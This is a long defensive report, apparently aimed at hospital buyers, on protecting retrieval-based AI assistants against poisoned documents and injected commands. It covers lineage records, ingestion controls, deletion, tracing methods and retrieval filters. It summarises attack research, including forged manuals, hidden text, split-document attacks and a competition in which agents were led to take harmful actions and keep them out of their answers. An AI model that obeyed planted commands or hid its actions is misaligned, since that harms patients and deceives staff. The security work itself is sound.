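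In Yang and colleagues' tests, with the same retriever, reranker and poisoned documents, P²A succeeded on 75% of questions with Vicuna-7B and 47% with Qwen2.5-14B. That 28-point difference is almost as large as the 29 points by which the reranker reduced the attack's success with Llama3-8B. The larger Qwen model also resisted the attack better than the 7-billion-parameter version on all three question sets. This is a substantial objection to the claim that the risk comes mainly from the integration, though all these models are small and fairly old. Size isn't a reliable guide to resistance, since the two-document attack InceptionRAG worked better on the stronger model.

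The best support for the integration argument may come from decisions whose effects are clear without an experiment. If no outsider can write to the store, r is zero for an outsider's poisoned document, whichever model answers. If the assistant has no way to send data outside the hospital, an injected command can't make it do so. Unlike a reranker's judgement, these protections don't depend on how cleverly the attacker writes.

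### Training models to ignore injected commands

The evidence that the risk comes from the model is much stronger when the hostile text is a command. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 models on the same scenarios. In a public competition, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack the models by planting text in emails, web pages, files and similar material. To succeed, an attack usually had to cause a harmful action and keep any mention of it out of the model's final answer. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.5) to 8.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro).

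That is a 17-fold difference with no change in the integration, and more capable models were only slightly more robust. Participants could see each response and try again, so the attacks were adaptive. They also saw the conversation in advance and knew exactly which action to cause, which real attackers rarely do. The researchers therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for attacks on a single turn of conversation. But if attempts were independent, an attacker with a 0.5% chance of success each time would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 200 tries.

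Developers have since trained newer models against automated attackers, and they publish the results in system cards, which describe a model's tests and known weaknesses. The rates below are for injected commands. The Claude models in the last two rows ran with extended thinking and without added safeguards.

| Test | Attack success rate | Does the attacker adapt? |
|---|---|---|
| Curated competition attacks, early 2026 (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 5: 2.0% within 15 attempts; GPT-5.6 Sol: 20.0% | No, the test reuses a fixed set |
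| Larger set of competition attacks (OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026)) | GPT-6 Astra: 8.5% within 15 attempts; GPT-5.6 Sol: 27.0% | No, the test reuses a fixed set |
| Coding tasks (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 5: 0.56% of attempts; Claude Opus 4.8: 7.03% | Partly, on earlier models |
| Web browsing (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 5: 3.7% of attempts; Claude Mythos 5: 29.7% | Yes, according to Anthropic |

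The figures in the first two rows aren't directly comparable, because the sets of attacks differ and GPT-5.6 Sol did noticeably worse on OpenAI's. They therefore don't show that Opus 5 is four times as robust as Astra. Anthropic warns that fixed sets can give a false sense of security, because a model may resist familiar attacks and still fall for new ones.

OpenAI also reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections in an internal test, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The test may favour Astra, because the attacks came from GPT-Red, an automated attacker, and OpenAI used the same approach to train Astra. GPT-Red is a strong attacker, though. OpenAI found that it succeeded in 84% of scenarios against the older GPT-5.1, compared with 13% for human testers. A success rate therefore means little without a description of the attacker. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests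 Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only about 0.05% of attacks typed in by a user, compared with 3.77% of those planted in material the model read, which is the kind of attack document systems face.

Anthropic's results also show how much the setting matters. Mythos 5 failed on 0.45% of attempts in coding and 29.7% in web browsing. The two tests used different attacks, so the setting doesn't explain the whole gap, but a buyer who saw only the coding figure would underestimate the risk in browsing. Claude Sonnet 5 failed on 0.93% of attempts in the browsing test, so upgrading from it to the more capable Mythos 5 would have made an unprotected assistant much easier to hijack. Extended thinking, which an integrator can switch on or off, also had large effects, lowering Opus 4.8's failure rate in coding from 17.4% to 7.0% but raising it in browsing from 17.8%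 to 31.5%.

With Anthropic's strongest safeguards on, the success rate of browsing attacks against Mythos 5 and Opus 5 fell to zero. These safeguards check incoming web content and separately block dangerous actions. The Decoder therefore describes Opus 5 as nearly immune in Anthropic's own software. That description may not apply to a hospital whose integrator rents the same model and builds a product without those safeguards. Zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios is also compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with attacks succeeding in up to about 2.3% of similar scenarios.

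### A plausible falsehood and a perfect model

Suppose a developer builds a model that always follows the hospital's instructions, never obeys a command in a document and never misreads a sentence. An attacker takes over a pump manufacturer's account on the supplier portal and uploads a revised manual. The manual is well written, cites a test report and gives the battery life as eight hours instead of four. A nurse then asks the model how long the pump will run.

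In a second case, the manufacturer really has fitted a better battery and uploads exactly the same manual. The question q and the context C are the same in both cases, so the model's answer M(q, C) is too. If it answers "eight hours", it is right about the new battery but wrong in the attack. If it answers "four hours", it is wrong about the new battery. If it declines, the nurse whose pump runs for eight hours doesn't get the correct answer. More training can change the model's answer, but the answer will still be the same in both cases.

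The model can do better only if something distinguishes the cases. Its general knowledge might help if the manual claimed that the battery lasted a year, but not with a believable figure for one pump. A genuine maintenance record in the context might contradict the manual, or the context could include a record showing that the upload came from an unfamiliar account. The assistant might also be able to look up the manufacturer's public notice. A good model would use any of these better than a poor one, but all except general knowledge depend on what the integrator and the hospital supply.

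A model that strictly follows an instruction to rely on the retrieved text will use that text even when it would otherwise treat it as unreliable. This can make its answers worse, for example when the documents are outdated.

### What follows for a buyer

The argument that the risk comes from the integration is nearly right for false documents but overstated for injected commands. Suppose the hospital wants each kind of attack to succeed at most 1% of the time. If the model follows 2% of the injected commands that reach its context, the hospital meets that target even when half of them get there. But if the model repeats 70% of the plausible falsehoods that reach its context, no more than about 1.4% of them can be let through. The controls on the store and the search therefore have to block nearly all false documents.

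A better model is worth paying for if the assistant reads outside email or web pages, especially if it can also send messages or operate other software. It may also misread fewer documents and notice more contradictions between them. However, it will not supply a missing manual, remove a withdrawn policy from the index or revoke an editing right that someone should never have had. If an assistant answers only from policies that three people can edit, the model's resistance to injection should matter little when choosing a supplier.

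Suppliers may offer a model's system card or safety certificate as evidence that their product is safe. These documents cover one version of the model, with particular settings and safeguards, in scenarios the tester chose. Anthropic, for example, selected its browsing scenarios so that the model always saw the attack. Its test therefore measures f with r set to 1, not whether a hospital's retriever would select a hostile page. The test also counts only successful injections, so repeating a false running time from a forged manual would not count as a failure. TechRepublic points out that OpenAI's figures are shares of attempts in a test, not the probability of a breach in use.

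The tests may not resemble the buyer's product either. VentureBeat noted that OpenAI's April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 measured prompt injection only with known attacks on connectors. OpenAI has since retired that test because recent models nearly always pass it. The outside test in the Astra card covers coding, computer use and tool use. It is a harder and more informative test of the model, but connectors are closer to what a hospital assistant uses. A supplier that quotes a system card figure should be able to show that its assistant runs the same model version with the same settings and safeguards, and to list anything it has connected to the model that the developer's test did not include.

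## Data lineage and control over what enters the store

To keep nearly all false documents out of its store, the hospital needs to know where each document came from and who let it in. Data lineage is a record of where each chunk came from, who changed it and what the system made from it. Ingestion controls admit or reject documents based on that record, and staff use it again when they have to remove something.

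Researchers have written much more about attacking the store than about protecting it. Most of the attack papers in the survey by Xu and colleagues study attacks that start with planted content, but only 4 of its 56 defence papers deal mainly with the store's integrity, provenance or repair. Two of those four are about tracing poisoned text after it has done harm, and the other two cover provenance and admission. Many of the controls below therefore rest on ordinary security practice and a few recent experiments.

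### Lineage, authenticity and truth

A text is authentic if it comes from its named source and nobody has altered it since. Software can detect alterations with a hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents. With the common SHA-256 method, the code has 64 characters, and changing one comma in the file produces a completely different code. A digital signature also identifies the signer, who creates it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature.

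Neither check has any bearing on whether the text is true.

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Signed | The manufacturer signs a manual that gives four hours, and the pump runs for four | A thief with the manufacturer's key signs a manual that gives eight |
| Unsigned | A technician's note records four hours, measured on the ward | A stranger's web page gives eight |

The same limit applies to content credentials, which are signed metadata recording who made a file and how it has changed. *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from the US National Security Agency and five partner agencies, recommends them but cautions that they don't show whether the content is true.

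The limits of provenance checks are clearest when the attacker is an insider. *Bounded Provisional Visibility* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which an insider with valid signing credentials attacked a system that checked only provenance. The attack succeeded as often as it did with no defence.

Lineage is still worth paying for. When a forged manual reads exactly like a genuine one, the hospital has a reason to investigate if the lineage record shows that the manual came from an account nobody had used for two years. If the forgery enters the store anyway, staff can use the record to find everything else that account has uploaded.

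### The record for one policy

The table shows what a buyer can ask the integrator to record for each chunk. The example is the rule on checking pump batteries before a transfer, with invented values.

| Field | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Policy office folder, document MT-014, section 3 | Finding everything from one source |
| Author or account | Policy officer's named account | Finding everything one account has changed |
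| Version | 4, replacing 3 | Preventing retrieval of both versions |
| Hash | One for the file and one for the chunk | Detecting later alterations |
| Time of ingestion | 9 November 2026, 14:20, batch 311 | Working out which answers a bad version could have affected |
| Approver | Head of medical devices | Knowing who accepted the change |
| Expiry | 8 November 2028, or when version 5 takes effect | Withdrawing old text on time |
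| Derived copies | One embedding, one summary, two cached answers, nightly backups | Deleting all of them |

The record needs a hash of the original file and a hash of the chunk, because ingestion changes the text, so the chunk's hash never matches the file's. If the hospital keeps only the file's hash, it can't detect edits made to the chunk directly in the store.

Xu, Zhou and colleagues attach similar details to every embedding in their system, including the ingestion batch, parent document and embedding model version. The batch number is useful when a faulty import brings in hundreds of files. The model version shows which embeddings the integrator has to recalculate after changing the model.

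The approver should be somebody other than the author, and the system shouldn't automatically enter the uploader's name as the approver. People who edit policies shouldn't be able to edit the record, because an employee who could alter both could delete the battery rule and the evidence of the deletion. NSA and its partners recommend a signed, append-only record, which lets software add entries but prevents anyone from changing old ones unnoticed.

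*Oracle Poisoning* (2026), a paper on attacks against the knowledge graphs that AI agents consult, proposes using a signed hash to link each entry's current state to the import or administrative action that produced it. The agent would see a warning on any entry without a valid chain. The proposal is still a design, and there is no evidence yet on how well agents would use the warnings.

### From submission to index

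A document can pass through seven controls. The delays are rough estimates for a hospital.

| Control | Stops | Misses | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved sources | Text from places nobody chose | False text from an approved source | Days to add a source, none afterwards |
| Limits on who may write | Edits by outsiders and most staff | Insiders and stolen accounts | None for permitted editors |
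| Holding area | Retrieval of unchecked text | Anything the checks wrongly pass | As long as the checks take |
| Removal of hidden text | Commands that readers can't see | Visible commands, false statements | Seconds |
| Duplicate and conflict checks | Floods of similar passages, open contradictions | A falsehood that contradicts nothing in the store | Seconds, or days if a person must decide |
| Approval of sensitive changes | Changes that a reviewer can recognise as wrong | Plausible falsehoods | Hours to days |
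| Versioned rollback | Further use of a bad version | Answers already given | None before publication, minutes to restore |

An entry on the list of approved sources should name a folder, a supplier's account or a particular section of a website, because a whole domain may include an open forum. A stricter list contains the hash of every approved document, and the system ignores any other document. In *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026), a hash list was the most effective defence tested on a graph-based system. It blocked every chunk from unlisted documents, but some attacks still succeeded because the software had extracted descriptions from those documents during indexing, and the descriptions passed the filter. The system therefore has to check documents before indexing as well as at retrieval.

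A hash list also can't distinguish a poisoned new document from a genuine amendment, and users of regulations need amendments most. The hospital has the same problem with every new manual, because staff get the old text until somebody decides to add the new hash.

Limits on who can write to the store often cover fewer routes than a buyer expects. *Oracle Poisoning* explains that text can get into the database through the ingestion pipeline, an administrator's direct access or a compromised supplier, even if the integrator has given the assistant read-only access. A hospital should ask for a list of every account that can write to the store, including automated ones. It can also connect the assistant to a folder of published policies that only three people can edit, rather than to the shared drive where everyone saves drafts.

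#### How long a document should wait

A holding area keeps new text out of search results until it has passed its checks. In tests by Xu, Zhou and colleagues, this delayed the first appearance of clean documents to 6.3 seconds. Their own design makes new text searchable within 3 milliseconds and hides it if the checks haven't finished by a deadline. The time for which anyone can retrieve unchecked text then has an upper limit:

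exposure ≤ T + δ

Unchecked text is searchable for at most T + δ, where T is the deadline for checking it and δ is the time the system takes to hide it once the deadline passes. With a deadline of 60 seconds and a hiding time of 1 second, the limit is 61 seconds, however long the queue for checking becomes.

When the checks fell behind, the deadline cut the median number of poisoned results to 7, from 34 when documents were published at once and checked later with no deadline. However, genuine documents sometimes disappeared temporarily because their checks were late. The deadline also doesn't protect against poisoned documents that the checks wrongly approve.

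This trade-off makes sense for a service that needs new text within a second. Hospital policies change a few times a month, and even an on-call list can wait six seconds. A hospital should require checks before publication unless a supplier can name a document whose delay would cause harm. The long delays come from human review, which may take two days for a manual.

#### Hidden text, duplicates and conflicts

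The software can detect hidden text by comparing what it extracts from a file with what a person would see on the page, then discard or flag the difference. This catches white text on a white background and comments in a page's source code. It may also catch useful material, such as the image descriptions that blind readers rely on, so for the hospital's own documents, flagging is safer than silent deletion. The control does not affect visible text, such as a sentence about an eight-hour battery.

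NSA and its partners recommend removing duplicate data because it distorts training. In a document store, near-copies can take up all five places in the context. Identical files have the same hash, so exact copies are easy to find. To find near-copies, the software can compare embeddings and flag groups of unusually similar chunks. Five PoisonedRAG passages that begin with the same question would probably stand out, but if an attacker plants only one passage, there are no duplicates to find.

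A conflict check compares a new document with what the store already contains on the subject. If a new manual gives eight hours and the current one gives four, the software should ask a person to decide. It can't reject the new manual automatically, because a genuine change to the figure would also conflict with the current manual. Single-document attacks like that of Lu and colleagues, which present the accepted answer as out of date, would probably trigger the check but look like an ordinary update to the reviewer.

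A check that compares documents in pairs would miss a false claim that an attacker has split between two pages, as in InceptionRAG, because neither page contradicts the manual on its own.

#### Approving changes and undoing them

A hospital cannot have two people review every document change, including those to canteen menus, so it needs a short list of subjects on which changes require approval. Obvious candidates are drug doses, device limits, patient identification, passwords and contact details for sending records. If 400 documents change in a month and 5% of them touch these subjects, staff have 20 changes to review.

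Reviewers need to do more than read a document, because a competent forgery reads well. If a manual gives a longer running time than before, the reviewer should confirm the change with the manufacturer, using a phone number the hospital already had. Approving documents without checking them adds delay and very little protection.

Deletions need approval too, since an insider can do as much harm by removing the battery rule as by changing it. But when a manufacturer reports a dangerous fault, the hospital can't leave the old instructions in use for two days while a committee meets. A sensible compromise is to let one authorised person suspend a document at once and have a second person confirm or reverse the suspension the same day. The assistant should tell the nurse that the policy is suspended, because otherwise it may answer from a less reliable source.

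For rollback, the system keeps earlier versions and records what each import added. *Utility Under Attack* (2026), a study of poisoned agent memories, recorded the identifier of every entry planted, so the researchers could restore the exact clean state without rebuilding the memory. A hospital, unlike the researchers, doesn't know in advance which entries are bad, so its system has to record identifiers for everything it writes.

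Staff then have to decide how much to withdraw. Xu, Zhou and colleagues advise using the narrowest scope that the evidence supports. If an attacker has taken over a supplier's account, the hospital should withdraw everything from that account, including genuine manuals, until someone has checked them. If one import was faulty, withdrawing that batch is enough. Removing only the document that a nurse complained about is quicker, but may leave other bad documents from the same account or batch in the store.

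### What deletion leaves behind

Deleting the original file leaves behind the chunks, embeddings, summaries and cached answers that the system made from it.

In August 2026, the Taiwanese blogger Eric published a small demonstration of this in *資料投毒與知識庫污染* (roughly, "data poisoning and knowledge-base contamination"), using one invented refund policy. The approved version allowed 30 days for a refund, and an unreviewed edit changed this to 180. Eric revoked the edit in the register of sources but did not rebuild the searchable copy, and all five test queries still retrieved the 180-day version. After a rebuild, the searchable copy no longer contained the revoked version.

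The demonstration had only 20 runs, and its simple word-matching search returned a single result, so its design made the outcome nearly certain. It does not measure how often real products fail this way. It does show that a screen listing a document as deleted is poor evidence of deletion, because the screen displays the register while the assistant uses the searchable copy. The same failure can happen without an attacker if a nightly rebuild crashes.

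Hiding a poisoned chunk from search is fast and should come first. Xu, Zhou and colleagues distinguish hiding a chunk from physically erasing it, which takes longer. A hidden embedding may remain in the index for a time, and snapshots or exports may preserve it afterwards. If the hospital later restores a backup, the poisoned text comes back. The system has to keep a list of revoked items for as long as any old copy exists, and apply the list after every restore.

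Embeddings need the same care as text, even if a supplier describes them as anonymous. Ammann and colleagues report that attackers can reconstruct the original data from embeddings with high accuracy. If the hospital deletes a document because it contained a patient's details, a surviving embedding may still disclose them.

Summaries are harder to clean up because one summary may draw on ten documents. The system can't remove one document's contribution, so it has to write a new summary from the other nine. Graph systems have the same problem with the entity descriptions they extract during indexing. Cached answers, which the system stores to save time on common questions, can keep repeating a deleted rule without a search. Notes in the assistant's memory also need clearing.

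The joint guidance acknowledges that an organisation may have to delete old material. The hospital can do this and still keep an append-only record if it erases the document's text but keeps its entry (the identifier, hash, dates and accounts involved). If it suspects an attack, it should also keep one sealed copy of the document outside the searchable store so that investigators can examine it.

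In Eric's post, staff verify a deletion through a chain of checks. They confirm that the register shows the version as revoked, that the system has marked everything made from it as invalid, that the live index has changed, and that a fixed test question no longer retrieves the old text. Finally, they check caches, replicas and backups. A supplier who reports a deletion as complete should be able to show the result of each check.

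### Tracing a bad answer to its source

Suppose a nurse reports that the assistant said a pump's battery lasts eight hours. If the system logged which chunks were in the context, staff can read them and find the suspicious one. The lineage record then identifies the account responsible for it. Many cases will need nothing more, but the log is essential. Without it, staff have to repeat the search, which may return different chunks if the store has changed.

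Staff who read only the five chunks can miss poisoned passages that ranked just below them. Once staff delete the first batch, those passages move up and the false answer returns. *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) describes a tracing method, RAGOrigin, that looks further down the ranking. It requires the question, the wrong answer and access to the store, but not the internal parameters of the retriever or of the model that gave the answer.

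RAGOrigin first ranks the store's texts by similarity to the question and divides them into groups of five. It gives the model one group at a time and checks whether the model repeats the wrong answer. It stops once half of the groups tested fail to produce that answer. For example, if the wrong answer is "eight hours", and texts 1 to 5 produce it but texts 6 to 10 produce "four", RAGOrigin stops with ten suspect texts.

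Each suspect then gets three scores:

- how similar its embedding is to the question's
- how well a small language model can predict the question after reading the text
- how well that model can predict the wrong answer after reading the text

The software puts the scores on a common scale and averages them. A clustering method splits the suspect entries into two groups, and the group with the higher average is presumed to be poisoned.

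In tests of nine attacks on five question collections, with five poisoned passages per question, RAGOrigin wrongly flagged at most 3% of the genuine texts it examined and missed fewer than 1% of the poisoned ones. With the flagged texts removed, the attacks succeeded on at most 1% of questions. Tracing one answer took about two seconds on a machine with eight high-end processors and cost no more than $0.0004 in model fees.

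The method worked much better when it examined more than the first five results. When restricted to those five, it missed 48% of the black-box PoisonedRAG passages, probably because all five were often poisoned and the clustering still had to put some of them in the innocent group.

The method also remained accurate against attackers who knew how it worked. On Natural Questions, accuracy stayed at 97% or above when attackers added genuine text, poisoned text aimed at another question, or specially tuned characters to their passages. An attack that needed two passages to appear together lowered accuracy to 96% at worst.

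These results are excellent, but the problem is easier than the hospital's. The method starts from a known wrong answer, so somebody must notice the error and report it honestly. An attacker could report correct answers as wrong and trick the hospital into deleting genuine policies. Zhang, Xin and colleagues recommend that a person check each case, and suspending a document during that check is safer than deleting it. The method handles single questions and attacks aimed at a particular answer, but not longer conversations or attempts to make the system worse in general.

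Because the clustering always makes two groups, it will flag some texts as suspect even if nobody has planted anything. To guard against this, the researchers also put the question to the model without any retrieved text. If the same wrong answer comes back, the model itself is the likely cause. This check identified 97% of ordinary errors in their test. It would probably fail on a withdrawn transfer policy, since the model couldn't have produced the old rule without the document. RAGOrigin would then flag the old policy as poison. Staff would be right to remove it, and the lineage record would show them that no attacker had planted it.

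#### Looking for poison before anyone complains

*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents TRACE, a method intended to detect an attack before the model answers. TRACE measures how strongly each word in the retrieved documents pushes the model towards giving an answer. It collects influential phrases that recur in several documents, then repeats the measurement with each phrase as the supposed answer. If influential words again recur across documents, it raises an alarm. The phrase that triggers the alarm is often the answer the attacker wanted, which TRACE identified in about 90% of cases on two collections and over 70% on the third.

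TRACE's highest detection rate and lowest false-alarm rate come from different settings. Its most sensitive setting detected more than 90% of PoisonedRAG attacks on nearly all of the six small models tested. A stricter setting lowered the false-alarm rate to 7.7%. A balanced setting, tested on three of the models, detected 88% of attacks and gave false alarms on 13% of clean questions.

Because attacks are rare, even a 13% false-alarm rate is too high for automatic blocking. If staff ask 10,000 questions a month and an attacker has poisoned 10 of them, the balanced setting would catch about 9 and raise about 1,300 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real. Chen, Chen and colleagues acknowledge this problem and present TRACE as a first screen, to be followed by other checks.

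TRACE raises even more false alarms when genuine documents agree with each other. Its false-alarm rate rose to 39% on 17 questions for which at least three genuine passages supported the right answer. A hospital whose policy, manual and training notes all correctly give four hours would be in that position. TRACE also misses attacks that rely on a single document. Its calculations require access to the model's parameters, so an integrator that rents a closed model can't run it on that model.

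For most buyers, a log of retrieved chunks and a complete lineage record should come before RAGOrigin or TRACE. RAGOrigin is worth adding if the store is large or open enough for an attacker to plant many passages. TRACE is hard to recommend for daily use in a hospital because of its false alarms.

### Official guidance and published standards

In May 2025, the US National Security Agency released joint guidance on AI data security, written with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) lists federal agencies, defence companies and operators of critical infrastructure among the intended readers. The guidance is advisory, so it binds a supplier only if a contract says so.

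Many of its recommendations suit a document store well. Organisations should use authoritative sources where they can and log the path that data follows through the system. They should check data before ingestion, sign it as it comes in and store each lasting change as a new entry, signed by whoever made it. The agencies also suggest asking outside providers to certify that their data contains no known compromised material, though a provider could truthfully certify this without having detected material that is compromised.

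The guidance never mentions retrieval-augmented generation, and most of it concerns training data. Its advice on digital signatures, for example, refers to data that changes a model's parameters. Documents in a store don't change those parameters, so a supplier could follow the advice and still leave every document in the store unsigned. The guidance also doesn't explain how to trace a chunk, an embedding or a summary back to its source, so a buyer who asks only for compliance with it would leave these derived copies uncovered.

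A false page that changes the answer to one question in 5,000 will hardly affect a system's overall accuracy, so hospital staff watching that figure will see no abrupt change. This could mislead the hospital if it follows the agencies' advice that slow changes in accuracy usually mean the system's data has become dated, while abrupt ones are more likely to mean an attack.

Published provenance standards mostly define how to write a record. The World Wide Web Consortium's PROV standard, from 2013, describes provenance in terms of entities (such as a file or a chunk), activities (such as splitting the file) and agents (such as the person who uploaded it). It can represent every field in the hospital's table, and using a common format would make it easier for the hospital to take its records along if it changed integrators. But a supplier can use the format and still leave out the approver or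 fail to update the list of derived copies, so the hospital has to specify the fields itself.

### Does lineage work for the open web?

Even if these controls work for policies and manuals, lineage may fail for web pages, which strangers write and can change at any time. Without an approved original, there is no trustworthy hash to compare a page with. NSA and its partners largely agree, noting that web-crawled data has no trusted curators and that a legitimate update can change a page completely, so the size of a change doesn't show whether the page can be trusted.

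When an approved website's domain registration lapses, a stranger can buy the domain and replace the content that the list still points to. The agencies estimate that buying enough lapsed domains to poison some large training collections costs about $1,000, and in one case as little as $60. A hospital that links to a dozen well-known institutions is less exposed than a collection with millions of links, but it could realistically be exposed through a guideline from a professional society that has since dissolved. Comparing each page with the hash from the last approved visit would reveal the change.

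The agencies mainly suggest trusting a claim only if many websites agree on it, so that an attacker would have to poison many sites. This consensus check may work for common facts. But only the manufacturer and a few resellers may publish the running time of a particular pump, and the resellers probably copied the manufacturer's figure, so the sites could all agree on a wrong number.

The agencies advise wiki publishers to leave time for review before releasing a snapshot, because attackers can make an edit just before a scheduled copy. The hospital can similarly index only text that has remained on the page for a week. New text would then reach the index a week late, and subtle edits that no volunteer notices would still get through.

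The objection is therefore right about admission. For most web pages, the hospital can't establish who wrote the text, and no record will show whether an unknown author is trustworthy. The objection is much weaker for investigation and clean-up. The system can save the address, the time of the visit, a hash and a copy of the text it read. If a page turns out to be false, staff can find every answer that used it and remove every summary based on it. The saved copy matters most when an assistant searches the web live, because by the time a nurse complains, the attacker may have restored the original page.

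The record can always name the person who added the site to the list of sources, and it should do so, along with the date. If nobody is willing to put their name to a source, the hospital has good reason to leave it out. The joint guidance similarly advises organisations that can't properly check web-crawled data not to use it until there are better ways to establish trust. A hospital could reasonably let its assistant use the open web for visitor information and bus times, but restrict answers about drugs and devices to documents that have an approver.

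## Filtering what is retrieved

Retrieval filtering is the set of rules and detectors that decide which retrieved chunks may reach the model. A hospital needs it because screening documents as they enter the store will miss some false ones, and because the store holds genuine text that some employees aren't allowed to read. Suppliers often sell four different functions under this name.

| Function | What it decides | Hospital example | What still gets through |
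|---|---|---|---|
| Permission check | Whether this user may see the chunk | A porter's question can't retrieve a patient's record | False text that the porter may read |
| Source-trust rule | Whether the source is good enough for this question | Answers about drug doses draw only on approved documents | False text from an approved source |
| Detection | Whether the chunk looks planted | The system drops a page that opens with the nurse's exact question | Falsehoods that read like ordinary documents |
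| Limit on influence | How far one passage can sway the answer | One page giving eight hours can't outweigh six giving four | Falsehoods that fill most of the context |

The name of a technique is a poor guide to its function. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Is Not One Event*, sorted 118 studies of RAG defences by what each experiment measured. Forty of them reranked passages or cut off low-scoring ones, and these measured five different kinds of protection, from secrecy to resistance to poisoning. (A reranker can also remove poisoned passages by accident, since it only judges relevance.)

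A supplier could truthfully advertise a perfect score on one kind of protection even if its system fails on another. In their own test, Liu and colleagues used a filter that blacked out any run of eight words copied from a protected document. Word-for-word copying of longer passages fell to zero, but an attacker who could ask three questions, adapting each to the previous reply, still recovered 48% of the hidden facts.

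### Permission checks before and after the search

The simplest permission check comes after the search. The system retrieves the five best-matching chunks from the whole store and drops those the user may not see. If four of the five chunks retrieved for a nurse come from personnel files, which the nurse may not see, only one is left, and a permitted policy that ranked sixth never reaches the model. A check before the search restricts the retriever to permitted chunks, so the nurse may read all five that it returns.

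Checking permissions after retrieval is also less safe, because restricted text has already left the store and any later fault can expose it. Liu and colleagues cite a test in which late checking exposed unauthorised text in 86.1% of queries. That rate comes from one set-up, but the advice to check earlier doesn't depend on it.

*Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (2026) describes the usual ways to enforce permissions. The integrator can label each chunk with the groups that may read it, keep a separate index for each group, or put a gateway in front of the database. All three need permission data that is current when the search runs. Some newer schemes build the policy into the embeddings, so that a question matches only documents under the same policy.

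A second permission check just before the chunks enter the context is still worthwhile. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes designs that do this. Because only a handful of chunks are left, the system can check each one's permissions directly in the source system, which would be too slow for the whole store.

#### When permissions change

A label on a chunk is a copy of a permission that the hospital manages elsewhere. If a manager closes a folder of 400 documents to one department, and each document has 25 chunks, the system has 10,000 labels to correct. A system that copies permissions every night at 2 a.m. would let the department retrieve the text for 17 hours after a 9 a.m. change.

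Labels that name groups instead of people reduce the problem, because when an employee leaves a group, the system only has to look up that person's current groups at the time of the question. A change to the folder itself still affects every chunk. Summaries and cached answers need permissions too, and it is safest if they inherit the strictest permission among their sources. Otherwise, a porter may get a cached answer that the system wrote for a consultant.

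Some products use a language model to judge who should see what. *ARBITER* (2025) tested such a filter on invented roles and reported 85% accuracy, which it described as too low for deployment. Liu and colleagues report that a simple fixed filter did better on a measure that combines missed and mistaken blocks. A model's judgement may be a useful extra check on badly labelled documents, but it shouldn't replace the labels.

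To investigate a leak, the hospital needs a record of each decision. *AGL-1* (2026), a proposed governance layer for company AI systems, lists the minimum contents: the query, the identity of the user or agent, the permission decision, the sources and their versions, and a reason code for allowing, denying or redacting.

### Separation between customers

The hospital's supplier probably serves other hospitals from the same machines. Often it stores all their chunks in one index, labels each chunk by customer, and has the application add the right label to every search. The separation fails if any part of the application omits the label. For example, a new reporting feature might search without it, or a shared cache might return one hospital's answer to another.

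The database can enforce the label, so that a search without one returns nothing. In a study that Liu and colleagues cite, this reduced leakage between customers from 0.2% to zero over 1,000 queries. This is weak evidence because there were so few leaks to begin with. The stronger argument is that the check no longer depends on the application's programmers remembering to include it. A separate index for each customer separates their data more fully but costs more to run.

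Separation must also cover the embeddings, because software can recover much of the original text from them. Encryption that preserves the distances between embeddings makes this harder. In one experiment in the survey, it lowered the recovered text's score for matching the original from 83 to 12 out of 100. In another, on clinical notes, the software recovered almost nothing even from unprotected embeddings, because it handled medical language poorly. A supplier shouldn't present a result like that as proof that embeddings are safe, since better-trained software might recover much more.

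### Rules about sources

*Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* points out that permission checks can let through an attacker's instructions if they are in a document that everyone may read. A source-trust rule reduces this risk by limiting which sources can be used for which questions. The hospital could require an approved document for any answer about a drug or device, exclude policies past their expiry date, and allow at most two chunks from one website into a context.

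To apply these rules, the system has to take the source from the lineage record and ignore whatever the document states about itself.

Trust can also be a matter of degree. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, combine it with a detector's estimate p of the probability that a chunk is poisoned. The system blocks the chunk if

p ≥ 1 / (1 + ρκ)

Here ρ is the harm from letting a poisoned chunk through divided by the harm from blocking a genuine one, and κ measures distrust of the source, with 1 as neutral. If a miss does ten times as much harm as a mistaken block, the blocking threshold for a neutral source is 1/11, or 9%. The threshold is 29% for a well-trusted supplier with κ = 0.25 and 0.5% for a dubious forum with κ = 20.

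To use the formula, the hospital must state how much harm a mistake would do, which is useful in itself. The experiments can't show how well the trust part works, because a chunk's source always revealed whether the chunk was poisoned. An attacker who takes over a trusted supplier's account also gains the trust placed in that supplier. Kumar and Sahaym therefore limit how far κ can fall, so that a good reputation never exempts a source from the detector.

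### Detecting planted passages with TRIS

Bin Munir and colleagues built TRIS to sit between the retriever and the model. It works in three layers:

1. It converts the retrieved passages into new embeddings with a different model, sorts them into three clusters, and keeps the largest cluster. If no cluster is clearly the largest, it keeps everything.
2. It compares the question with the first 20 tokens of each passage and discards the passage if the words or short phrases overlap too much. This targets poisoned passages that open with a copy of the question.
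3. It has a language model answer the question from memory, then discards passages that strongly contradict that answer, unless they show signs of a legitimate update. If the model is unsure, the passage stays.

By default, the third layer runs only when the first two disagree. The design assumes that genuine passages form the largest group, that poisoned passages have a recognisable structure, and, for the third layer, that the model already contains the correct information.

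When five of the 50 retrieved passages were poisoned, TRIS cut the success rate of the PoisonedRAG attack from 67% to 3% on Natural Questions, from 87% to 14% on HotpotQA and from 64% to 4% on MS-MARCO. Accuracy under attack recovered to within 2, 16 and 6 percentage points, respectively, of its level without an attack. The default setting took about 12 milliseconds per question.

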